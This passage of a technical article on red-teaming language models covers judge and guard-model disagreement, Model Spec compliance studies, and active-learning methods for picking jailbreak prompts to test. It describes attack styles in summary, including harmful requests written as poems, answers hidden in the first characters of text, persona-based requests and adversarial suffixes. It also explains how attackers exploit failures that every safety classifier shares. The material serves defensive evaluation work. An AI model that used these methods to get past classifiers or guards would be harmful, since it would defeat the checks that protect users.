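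The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and labeled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges labeled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

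| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in scenarios with at least one failure is expected, because five very different answers are less likely to all be acceptable. They should also be less likely to all be unacceptable, yet in the last row all five were unacceptable 4.6 times as often as in random scenarios. When Zhang and colleagues sampled scenarios at different levels of disagreement among the OpenAI models, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7 percent at the low end to 9.7 percent at the high end.

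Some of these failures come from contradictions in the spec. It requires models to assume that users mean well, but it also restricts risky information. If a user asks for something that could serve either research or harm, helping may violate the restriction, while refusing may violate the requirement to assume good intent.

The failure rates depend heavily on the judges. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini flagged 36.5 percent. Two judges gave the same verdict 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 52 percent if each had flagged 40 percent of responses at random. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.42. If one judge's flag is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4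 percent. Part of that increase may reflect the judges' doubts about the rule, because "ambiguous" also counts as a failure. The higher figure is therefore useful for finding unclear rules, but not as a count of unsafe responses.

The experiment shows that disagreement between models is correlated with failure to meet the spec among generated value conflicts. It doesn't show the same for jailbreaks. The requests are awkward but mostly ordinary, and dangerous biological and chemical requests are under-represented because safeguards stopped the models from writing many of them.

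The study also scores answers by the values they favour, and doesn't test a pessimistic and an optimistic classifier. Answers can favour very different values without any of them being unsafe. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested legal alternatives, and the judges passed every answer. In another scenario, the five models agreed but all failed. They refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which violated the spec's instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion.

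To calculate this disagreement score, a team must also have already run the prompt on every model, including the target, so the score could reduce the number of responses to judge but not the number of queries. Two classifiers that read only the prompt, by contrast, can help the team choose which prompts to run before it runs any of them.

On Anthropic's alignment blog, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that taking the values from Claude's conversations and using Claude models as graders may have biased the results. They also say that differences in training, not just gaps in the spec, may have caused some of the disagreement.

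### Enrichment and coverage

The 4.6-fold increase is an enrichment, the failure rate inside a region divided by the overall rate. A team that tests only in that region also needs to know its coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it:

coverage = region's share of the candidates × enrichment

If a region holds 10 percent of the candidate prompts and failures are 4.6 times as common there as overall, it holds 46 percent of the failures. Suppose 500 of the team's 100,000 candidates are failures. The region then has 10,000 prompts, 230 of which are failures. Testing 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the region would find about 23 failures, compared with about five from the whole pool. But even if the team tested the entire region, it would miss the other 270 failures, or 54 percent of the total.

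A region of this size would need ninefold enrichment to contain 90 percent of the failures, whereas one three times as large would need only 3.3-fold enrichment to contain 99 percent. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' results what share of the failures their high-disagreement set contains, because their counts follow a de-duplication step that favoured scenarios with more disagreement.

Results from Yang and colleagues make it possible to work out both quantities for a real strict and loose pair. They wrote 538 risky queries in Chinese, disguised them in 21 ways to make 8,877 attack prompts, and collected responses from four large models. Several strong language models supplied the reference labels, and three experts checked samples of them. Seven guard models then graded the responses. On the attack prompts, Qwen3Guard caught 45.4 percent of the unsafe responses when its "controversial"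 verdicts counted as safe and 60.2 percent when they counted as unsafe. It wrongly flagged 6.8 and 14.9 percent of the safe responses, respectively. Combined with the number of responses of each kind, these rates give the following breakdown:

| Qwen3Guard's two modes | Share of all responses | Share of unsafe responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 14.6% | 45.4% | 63% |
| They disagree | 9.5% | 14.8% | 31% |
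| Both say safe | 76.0% | 39.8% | 11% |

The two modes disagree on about a tenth of the responses, and these include only 15 percent of the unsafe ones, an enrichment of 1.6. A true pessimistic estimate would leave no unsafe responses in the bottom row, but the strict mode missed two in five. A team looking for failures would find them twice as often among the responses that both modes flag as among the ones they disagree on.

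These figures are for a guard model that reads the target model's response. A classifier that has to predict the response from the prompt alone would probably do worse. But some of the misses may come from differences between Qwen3Guard's policy and the reference policy, as with the sentence about smoking.

### Where judges and guard models disagree most

Language-model judges agree most about overt harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade GPT-4o-mini's responses to about 350 prompts, in English and five other languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha for whether a response was safe ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French on prompts about violence, crime and self-harm. It was between −0.04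 and −0.01 in every language on prompts about advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and about automated decisions, such as hiring.

In those regulated areas, the judges still gave matching verdicts 74 to 79 percent of the time, but two judges who each labeled a random 88 percent of responses safe would match 79 percent of the time. Alpha can also be misleadingly low when almost all the labels are the same, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both alpha and the match rate.

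The judges disagree at least partly because they apply different policies. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges called far fewer unsafe. Most judges were also fairly self-consistent. Haiku gave matching verdicts across translations of the same response 80 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini always did, so running the same judges again would mostly reproduce the disagreement.

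Agreement between model judges and humans also varies with the criterion and the type of prompt. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares a majority vote of three models with a human consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 for the criterion "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". It is easier to check whether a response refers someone to help than whether it embellishes a delusion. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts.

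Guard models and general-purpose judges can disagree because they measure different things. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) used a Qwen model to judge whether responses helped with a harmful task, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, to grade the same 5,040 responses for unsafe content. Agreement between the two (kappa) ranged from −0.24 to 0.42, depending on which model had written the responses. Model families differed clearly under the Qwen judge in how their responses changed when a prompt was described as a test, but most of those differences faded under Llama Guard.

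*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar split in one of its test scenarios. Two large general-purpose judges agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.798, but their kappas with Llama Guard 3 were only 0.275 and 0.236. A team shouldn't simply side with the majority here, because the two general judges may share a mistake or be assessing something other than what the team intended.

Guard models also differ in which harms they cover. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) combines Llama Guard 3 with Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, while WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation. *RAG-Safety-Bench* counts a response as unsafe if at least two of the three guards flag it, so a response whose harm falls within only one guard's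 policy will usually count as safe, even when the harm is clear.

Attacks make automated judges less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. An automated judge had already called all of these responses harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them, or 78 percent, harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. They would do better on an ordinary batch, which contains many plain refusals, but their low accuracy here is relevant to a red team's list of successes because a judge has flagged those responses too. Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless responses has a 63 percent chance of at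 least one false success.

Yang and colleagues found the same deterioration in guard models. On plain queries, most guards differed from the reference labels in fewer than 8 percent of cases in most harm categories. On attack prompts, six of the seven guards differed from them in 14 to 24 percent of cases in every category. The rates were highest on average for sexual and vulgar content and for a miscellaneous group. The seventh guard, PolyGuard, labeled 69 percent of the safe responses unsafe.

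Guard models can also agree because they make the same errors. One attack hides a harmful answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text and asks the target model to extract it. This attack drew unsafe responses 91 percent of the time, and no guard model caught more than about a quarter of them.

### Training on difficult examples

If a classifier can learn most from examples that produce disagreement, training on those examples should improve it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tried this in *Safety Through Reasoning* with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran the model four times on each training example, and it was right all four times on 85 percent of them. They classed an example as difficult if the model got it right two or three times, then added extra copies of the difficult examples to the training set and trained the model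 again.

The F1 score on safety benchmarks rose by about 0.5 percent, a small gain given that scores typically varied by up to 0.005 between repeated runs. On two benchmarks with custom policies, the average fell from 0.878 to 0.875. Sreedhar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the difficult examples, but the overall score fell.

The experiment provides little evidence about label savings. Every example was already labeled and in the training set, so the second round only changed how often the model trained on it. A red team would label new prompts, which could help more. The main results also do not include a second round with randomly chosen extra copies, so additional training may explain part of the gain. Finding the examples that the model got right only some of the time also requires labels. Without them, a team can see that the four verdicts conflict but cannot tell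 whether the prompt is difficult, ambiguous or outside the policy.

### Identically trained models

Models can disagree even when they have learned from the same data and the same rules. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets (the text from which a model first learns language), changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They sampled 20 responses from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

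| What two models share | Correlation between their failure rates | Reliable failures that carry over | Success of the best prompts on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 92% |

A reliable failure is a prompt that works at least nine times in ten. For the 10 percent of prompts that worked most often on one model, the last column shows their success rate on the other model as a percentage of their rate on the first. Repeating the pretraining causes most of the drop, and also changing the data adds little. The ranking of attacks is even less stable. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

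Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on similar principles shouldn't diverge dramatically unless the principles are contradictory or ambiguous. But Chang and colleagues' models had identical safety training and still failed on different prompts, which makes disagreement weaker evidence of flawed principles. A team should read the principles and find a contradiction or ambiguity before blaming them for a disagreement.

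These results also limit how far a team can use uncertainty about one model to predict another's failures. Suppose the team trains a strict and a lenient classifier on results from an open model and uses them to choose tests for a different target. Chang and colleagues compared actual failures, which are more direct evidence about a model than a classifier's uncertainty. If about 39 percent of even these reliable failures stop being reliable after a new pretraining run on the same data, the new model's true behavior can easily fall outside the estimates built for the old one. The region where the old classifiers disagree may then miss many of the prompts the team knows least about.

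The largest models in the experiment had one billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller or larger in commercial chatbots, which have far more. The automated judge also missed many refusals. When the researchers corrected for this using an audit of the labels, the average failure rate fell from 52.8 percent to 27.8 percent. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely in the researchers' own labels for four of the models.

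Old results remain useful for finding failures, because the strongest prompts kept 93 percent of their success rate across separate runs on the same data. Old results are less reliable for identifying safe prompts. If a developer changes only the safety training, most earlier results may still hold, although a real update usually changes more than the order of the examples. After a new pretraining run, the team should first rerun its most successful attacks, then retest a sample of the prompts that the old model handled safely.

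## Unsafe inputs that both estimates call safe

A team that follows the disagreement rule never tests the 88,000 prompts that both classifiers label safe, however many failures they contain.

### A group the learner never tests

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives a simple example of sampling bias, the distortion that arises when labelled examples no longer represent the inputs of interest. The original has four groups of points on a line. To turn it into a red-teaming problem, suppose a team orders 100,000 candidate prompts for a poorly defended chatbot by risk score:

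| Group, from lowest score to highest | Share | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 45% | all safe |
| Harmful requests written as poems | 5% | all unsafe |
| Chemistry questions | 5% | lower-scoring half safe, higher-scoring half unsafe |
| Known jailbreaks | 45% | all unsafe |

The learner must choose one threshold, and every threshold mislabels some inputs. The best one lies just below the poems and mislabels only the 2,500 safe chemistry questions, an error rate of 2.5 percent.

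Many practical learners label a few random inputs, fit a classifier, and then repeatedly test whichever input is closest to the classifier's boundary. With ten random labels, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten come from the everyday questions and the jailbreaks. The learner then puts its threshold about halfway between those groups, among the chemistry questions, and tests the nearest one. Each result moves the threshold only a little, so the next test is also a chemistry question. The threshold settles in the middle of the chemistry group and mislabels all 5,000 poems, an error of 5 percent. With an endless supply of prompts, further labels would never correct this error.

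For a red team, this is worse than a doubling of the error, because the learner's mistakes are all missed failures, while the best threshold's are all false positives. A strict threshold at one end of the chemistry group and a lenient one at the other would both label every poem safe.

After the same ten labels, CAL keeps every threshold between the highest-scoring safe prompt and the lowest-scoring unsafe one, rather than picking a single threshold. Some of these thresholds classify the poems as safe and others as unsafe, so the poems are still eligible for testing. If a perfect threshold exists, CAL always keeps it, so CAL can't wrongly dismiss a group.

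No threshold is perfect here, and CAL can fail as it did with the rare dialect. If it tests a safe chemistry question before a poem, it discards every threshold below that question. All the remaining thresholds label the poems safe, so CAL never tests a poem. There are twice as many poems as safe chemistry questions, so this happens one time in three.

DHM, a noise-tolerant successor by Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu and Claire Monteleoni, avoids this problem. It keeps every classifier whose error on the inputs seen so far is within a margin of the lowest, so a few safe chemistry questions don't eliminate the thresholds below the poems. When all the remaining classifiers agree on an input, DHM adds it to the training data with that label. Some of these labels may be wrong, but each wrong label raises every remaining classifier's measured error equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

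As in the five-language example, two trained classifiers are a poor substitute for the full set of survivors because both may label the poems safe.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a related problem in an attempt to reduce a guard model's false positives. The developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe but added no matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, which suggested that the model had begun to classify the entire topic as safe. They then paired every safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. They weren't using active learning, but the relabelled examples also came from near the boundary and didn't represent the rest of the topic.

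### A minimum chance of testing every prompt

One remedy is to give every prompt some chance of being tested, even if all the classifiers agree about it. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) prove that a learner will eventually reach the best classifier in a finite class, whatever the distribution of inputs, if it tests each input with at least some fixed minimum probability and weights each result by one divided by the probability of testing that input.

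Suppose the team in the poem example has 1,000 tests and sets the minimum at 0.2 percent. It tests about 190 of the 95,000 prompts outside the chemistry group, including about ten poems, and has 810 tests left for chemistry questions. Each tested poem counts as 500 prompts, so the ten count as 5,000. Each tested chemistry question counts as about six, so the 405 safe ones count as about 2,500. With these weights, the learner moves its threshold below the poems. Without them, it would compare ten poems with 405 safe chemistry questions and leave its threshold where it was.

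This takes 19 percent of the tests away from the boundary, and about one time in 20 it fails because it happens to test too few poems to move the threshold. Smaller groups get less protection. If the pool had only 500 poems, there would be a 37 percent chance of testing none of them.

A low minimum also makes the estimates noisy, because a single result can stand for hundreds of prompts. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' worst case, an active learner with minimum probability *p* needs 2/*p*² times as many labels as a passive learner, or 200 times as many at a minimum of 10 percent. Dasgupta's slides, *Recent advances in active learning*, give a milder bound, in which the number of inputs the learner must see grows as 1/*p*.

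Their own rule for choosing the probabilities has no minimum. It gives an input a higher probability of being tested the more the surviving classifiers' predictions differ, and zero probability if the predictions are all the same. The rule is sound when the surviving classifiers include the best one with high probability. A team with only two classifiers would need to add a minimum.

The weights also give unbiased error estimates for classifiers outside the class that guided the tests, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* points out. A team that later switches to a different kind of safety classifier could therefore reuse its old results, as long as the target model hasn't changed.

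### The cost of the first failure

Failures in the agreed-safe region are likely to be rarer than the poems. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows how hard it is to find a rare group by requesting labels. Suppose the unsafe prompts fill one narrow band of the risk score, covering 0.1 percent of all prompts. The band could be any of 1,000 slots of equal size, and the team doesn't know which. A safe result rules out only the slot tested, so the team has to test about 500 slots for an even chance of finding the band. For a band that covers a fraction *e* of the inputs, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/*e*, however the learner chooses its tests.

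Once the team has one unsafe prompt, it knows that the lower edge of the band is below that prompt's score and the upper edge is above it. Two binary searches of about ten tests each then locate the edges closely enough for a total error below 0.1 percent. Nearly all the tests are therefore spent finding the first failure. If the band covered 1 percent of prompts, random testing would find it after 100 tests on average, and the binary searches would again take about 20.

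A true pessimistic estimate would leave every untested slot contested, as in the rectangle example. If a practical strict classifier labels most of the range safe after a few hundred tests, it relies on the assumption that no such band exists there, since the labels from those tests can't have ruled one out.

### Searching for a counterexample

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) notes that a random batch of text is unlikely to contain hate speech, while a web search quickly turns up examples for training a filter. The paper models this ability to find rare examples as a search oracle. The learner gives the oracle its version space, and the oracle returns an input that every classifier in that space mislabels, along with the correct label, or nothing if no such input exists.

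CAL never requests a label for such an input, because the survivors all agree on it and it therefore lies outside the disagreement region. Requiring every survivor to be wrong also rules out unhelpful counterexamples, such as a prompt just beyond the edge of one classifier's unsafe band, which shows only that this edge is slightly off. An error shared by every survivor shows that the whole class of rules is too simple or that the learner has missed a group.

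The LARCH algorithm combines searches with ordinary labels. It starts with a very simple class, such as one containing only the rule "everything is safe", and can move to a series of richer classes if needed.

1. It asks the oracle for a counterexample to the current version space.
2. If the oracle returns one, LARCH moves to the simplest class that can fit all the labels so far.
3. If the oracle returns nothing, LARCH stops if it has reached its target error, and otherwise halves the error it allows.
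4. It runs CAL on the new version space and returns to the first step.

Suppose each richer class allows one more unsafe band on the risk score. For a single band, the disagreement coefficient can be as high as 1,000 at a target error ε of 0.1 percent. The first search returns an unsafe prompt, and the coefficient is at most 4 among bands that contain it. In the poem example, two bands can label all 100,000 prompts correctly, one covering the poems and the other running from the middle of the chemistry questions to the top of the scale. LARCH would need at most about 12 searches here, plus a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

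A human red-teamer can act as the oracle. The 2016 paper gives the example of an editor who watches the output of a hate-speech filter and spots a clear case that got through. The equivalent instruction for a red team would be to find a failure that both classifiers label safe, so a successful jailbreak that the strict classifier already flags would not count. Some automated red-teaming methods reward diversity, which also encourages searching beyond familiar attacks but doesn't direct the search toward mistakes that both classifiers share.

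LARCH treats an empty search by the oracle as proof that no counterexample exists and uses it to decide when to stop. A person's search can't provide that proof, since a red-teamer who spends a week on the agreed-safe region and finds no failure may have missed one because nobody thought of writing a request as a poem. The theory also counts each search as one query, while a real one may take hours. Beygelzimer and colleagues expect searches to take more effort than labels, so LARCH uses labels wherever it can make progress with them.

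### Errors that both estimates share

Disagreement between the two estimates can't reveal an error they both make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the error that all judges share from the error specific to each judge, and points out that disagreement carries information only about the latter. Suppose a response has a true harm score of 8, and scores of 5 or more count as unsafe. If a shared error lowers both estimates by 5 points, and individual errors raise one by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5, the estimates are 3.5 and 2.5. Both label the response safe, and the one-point gap between them comes entirely from the individual errors because the shared error cancels.

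If two classifiers each missed 10 percent of failures independently, 1 percent of failures would get past both, compared with 10 percent if they missed the same failures. When the lenient classifier flags only prompts that the strict one also flags, as with the team's pair, it misses every failure the strict one misses. Those failures all fall in the agreed-safe region, so the lenient classifier adds no protection.

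Classifiers that don't nest in this way still share errors if they learn from the same data. An attack missing from the training set is new to both, and both learn any mistake the judge made consistently. Researchers have studied this most closely in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that a group of reward models was more robust than a single one, especially when each member had its own pretraining run, but a language model could still exploit errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with *n* unbiased reward models the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but adds that real reward models tend to share flawed preferences, which limits the benefit of adding more.

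Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on a large benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, two wrong classifiers always agree, so a red team needs to know how often both are wrong about the same prompt. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were unanimous.

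Separate training data may not remove all of the overlap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined several jailbreak defences built around the same target model. Differences in how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model accounted for 71 percent of the association between the defences' failures, and the rest was no larger than the variation between repeated attacks. The researchers had expected the shared model to explain why the defences failed together. They leave the cause open because the benchmark's construction and the shared automatic grader could also have contributed.

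Attackers have good reason to look for these shared errors, because contested prompts are less likely to work. The red team has already tested contested prompts, and the developer has probably fixed many of the failures there. If the developer also uses the classifiers as filters, it may block or escalate any prompt that either one flags. Suppose 88 of the 88,000 prompts that both classifiers call safe cause failures. A user who sends one of the 88,000 at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. An attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one prompt that works, and can then reuse and share it.

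### Joint failures in ARES

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, can hide a similar joint failure. If the language model gives a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly, training makes similar responses more likely.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system to look for such cases. An attacking model combined a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request, such as a forensics expert asking for a deepfake to show a jury. It also wrote one harmful and one safe response. A separate judge graded the target model's own response for harm, while the reward model scored the prepared pair. Together, these results showed whether the target model, the reward model or both had failed.

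The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and the reward model also came from the Qwen3 family. The discovery rate for failures was 63.5 percent in the first round and 4.3 percent in the second, after the researchers retrained both models. These rates combine different kinds of failure, so they don't show how common joint failures were.

The repair experiments give indirect evidence that the reward model's mistakes mattered. When Liang and colleagues retrained only the language model and kept the original reward model, 86 percent of its responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, were safe. When they corrected the reward model first, the figure was 95 percent. This full repair used more attack data, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it had already reached 91 percent with 2,000 examples, while the language-model-only repair used 3,000 attack prompts. A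 team that finds a failure its classifiers missed should correct the classifiers as well as the target model, because otherwise the classifiers may miss the next failure too.

The drop to 4.3 percent is weaker evidence about failures elsewhere. ARES covers single-turn requests in ordinary language, and Liang and colleagues didn't design it for attacks such as adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an optimiser appends to a prompt. The judge was also a Qwen model, so it may have missed the same harm that the language model and the reward model missed. As a check, three security researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 responses and agreed with every "safe" verdict.

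### A random audit of the agreed-safe region

A team may have an accurate classifier but be unable to show that it is accurate. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman distinguish the labels needed to find a good classifier from those needed to verify it. If the target model has no failures, a learner that starts with the rule "everything is safe" has zero error before running any tests. But if a narrow unsafe band could be anywhere, the learner still needs on the order of 1/*e* labels to show that its error is at most *e*. A red team that has to support a release decision needs this verification.

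A team can measure the failure rate in the agreed-safe region directly by drawing prompts at random from the region and testing them all. If a fraction *r* of the region causes failures, the chance that *n* random tests find none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 percent and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So if 300 tests find no failures, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

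| Random tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could remain among 88,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | about 880 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 260 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 88 |

An audit of 300 prompts takes 30 percent of the team's budget away from the disagreement region, and lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.1 percent would require three times the entire budget. If one of the 300 tests finds a failure, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Estimators that reweight targeted tests can add evidence from the rest of the budget, but only about regions the team has sampled.

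The same arithmetic applies to checks on judges. Even if all 100 responses in Liang and colleagues' human review had been judged "safe", perfect agreement would still be consistent with up to 3 percent of such verdicts being wrong.

The audit's limit also depends on the judge. If the judge misses two in five unsafe responses, as Qwen3Guard's strict mode did on Yang and colleagues' attack prompts, a limit of 1 percent on detected failures becomes about 1.7 percent on all failures. With one response per prompt, the audit measures how often responses are unsafe, so it can easily miss a prompt that works one time in ten. The limit also applies to random draws from the team's candidates, but attackers don't choose prompts at random, and hundreds of prompts could still work under a 1 percent limit.

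An audit is a poor way to find rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 tests will find none. The team could do better if it knew which parts of the agreed-safe region were more likely to contain failures.

### Sampling by cluster

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) looks for such parts by grouping similar inputs before requesting any labels. The method arranges the inputs in a tree, where large clusters divide into smaller ones. The learner picks a cluster and tests a random member. If the labels in a cluster are mixed, the learner moves down to the smaller clusters. It can reuse the earlier results, because a random draw from a large cluster is also a random draw from whichever smaller cluster contains it. When the budget runs out, every input gets the majority label of its cluster.

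The learner picks clusters in proportion to their size multiplied by an upper limit on the share of members that are currently mislabeled. As evidence builds up, a cluster that looks safe gets fewer tests, but testing never stops. In the poem example, one large cluster might contain both the everyday questions and the poems, with poems making up a tenth of its members. In that case, 29 random tests would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one poem. The mix of labels would then prompt the learner to look inside the cluster.

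Suppose the 88,000 agreed-safe prompts form one cluster in which every test comes back safe, while the 9,000 contested prompts remain an even mixture. With 3/*n* as the upper limit for the safe cluster, the two regions get equal shares of the tests after about 59 safe results. Over a 1,000-test budget, the agreed-safe region would receive roughly 290 tests. This diverts about as many tests from the contested region as the 300-test audit, but the learner can redirect the tests as soon as a failure appears.

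Dasgupta and Hsu tried the method on a dataset of 43,500 examples in seven classes, the rarest of which had about six members. Random sampling needed over 8,000 labels on average to find at least one example of every class, and cluster sampling needed 880. A red team might see a similar gain if the failures it was looking for formed their own clusters, but whether they do depends on how the team measures similarity. Raw word counts gave poor clusters on newsgroup posts, so the researchers tried other ways of representing the text. Clustering by topic might scatter the poems among harmless questions on the same subjects.

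Noisy prompts can also draw tests away from a hidden group. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size. In one, 5 percent of the labels differ from the majority, and a further split would separate them perfectly. In the other, the labels are evenly mixed, and no split can help. The learner takes ten times as many tests from the second cluster, where they achieve nothing, so it does worse than random sampling. In a red team's pool, the first cluster could be mostly harmless questions with a few disguised attacks, and the second could be prompts that the target model answers unsafely half the time. Out of 1,000 tests, the first cluster would get about 90, compared with 500 under random sampling.

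## How adaptive red-teaming chooses its next test

The learners described so far pick tests from a pool of existing prompts. Many red teams instead have a language model write new ones. In adaptive red-teaming, the results of earlier tests determine what the model writes or which attack the team tries next.

### Pools and made-up inputs

In learning theory, a membership query is a request for the label of an input that the learner has constructed. Constructing inputs helps little when the only feature is a single risk score, because a pool of 100,000 prompts will usually contain one close to any score the learner might test. It can help much more when there are many features, because the pool may not contain the most informative combination.

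In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Dravyansh Sharma compares the two kinds of learner on linear classifiers, assuming that labels are always correct. For *n* features and an error of ε, a learner that makes up its inputs needs roughly *n* · log(1/ε) labels, whatever the distribution of inputs. If the boundaries of the classifiers pass through the origin, a learner with a large enough pool can match this, up to a factor of about log³ *n*, when two conditions hold:

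- the probability that an input lies exactly on any given boundary is zero;
- every range of directions from the origin, together with the opposite range, contains some of the inputs.

Opposite directions count because a boundary through the origin puts them on opposite sides, so the learner can test one and reverse the label.

If either condition fails, a pool may be a poor substitute. Sharma constructs distributions on which every pool learner needs labels in proportion to 1/ε, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, while a learner that makes up its inputs needs labels only in proportion to log(1/ε). At an error of 0.1 percent, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 labels versus about 7. Using a binary feature, a common design choice, is enough to break the zero-probability condition. If the feature equals 1 for prompts about chemistry and 0 for the rest, all the prompts on other subjects lie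 exactly on the boundary where the feature is zero. The guarantee then no longer covers the team's problem, though the problem may still be easy.

Even when both conditions hold, saving labels requires more unlabelled inputs. Sharma's pool learner runs an algorithm that requests labels for made-up inputs, and replaces each of these inputs with the pool prompt closest to it in direction. The two have the same label unless the made-up input is very near the boundary, and Sharma modifies the algorithm to tolerate wrong labels there. The pool therefore needs a prompt near every direction the algorithm might query. If the prompts' directions are evenly spread and there are three features, about 1 prompt in 66 lies within 10 degrees of a given direction or its opposite. With ten features, only about 1 in 27 million does.

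Sharma also proves that, with three or more features, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution meets both conditions but still requires about 1/ε labels. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how many inputs lie far from the centre of the distribution. For light tails, such as those of a bell curve, CAL with a fixed pool needs labels only in proportion to a power of log(1/ε), but for very heavy tails it can need about 1/ε.

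A team with 100,000 candidate prompts and an embedding of 1,000 numbers can't rely on the logarithmic figure. A generator might fill the gaps in the pool, but it would have to turn feature values back into text, and the resulting prompt might not have those values.

Generating prompts also changes the distribution for which the label bounds are stated. A bound that guarantees at most 1 percent error normally refers to inputs from the same source as the tests. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 percent of requests written as poems and 0.5 percent of everything else. Its error is about 0.8 percent on user traffic if 1 percent of user prompts are poems, but about 15 percent on the generator's prompts if half of them are poems. With an adaptive generator, the mix of prompts changes after every round, and so does the disagreement coefficient.

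Sharma shows that a learner can keep its error low on user traffic while taking its tests from a generator with a different distribution, provided that user traffic meets the zero-probability condition and the generator covers every range of directions or its opposite. A generator that has narrowed to a few successful topics won't provide that coverage. The result also requires a linear rule that labels every input correctly, which is why a test on an odd prompt can determine the labels of ordinary ones.

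### Three prompts and the rules that choose among them

The team needs a rule for choosing among candidate prompts, whether they come from a pool or a generator. For example, three prompts might each have a predicted failure score between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation. A prompt counts as unsafe if its score is at least 0.5, and the bounds lie two standard deviations above and below the prediction.

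| Prompt | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Bounds | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.86 to 0.94 | unsafe | unsafe |
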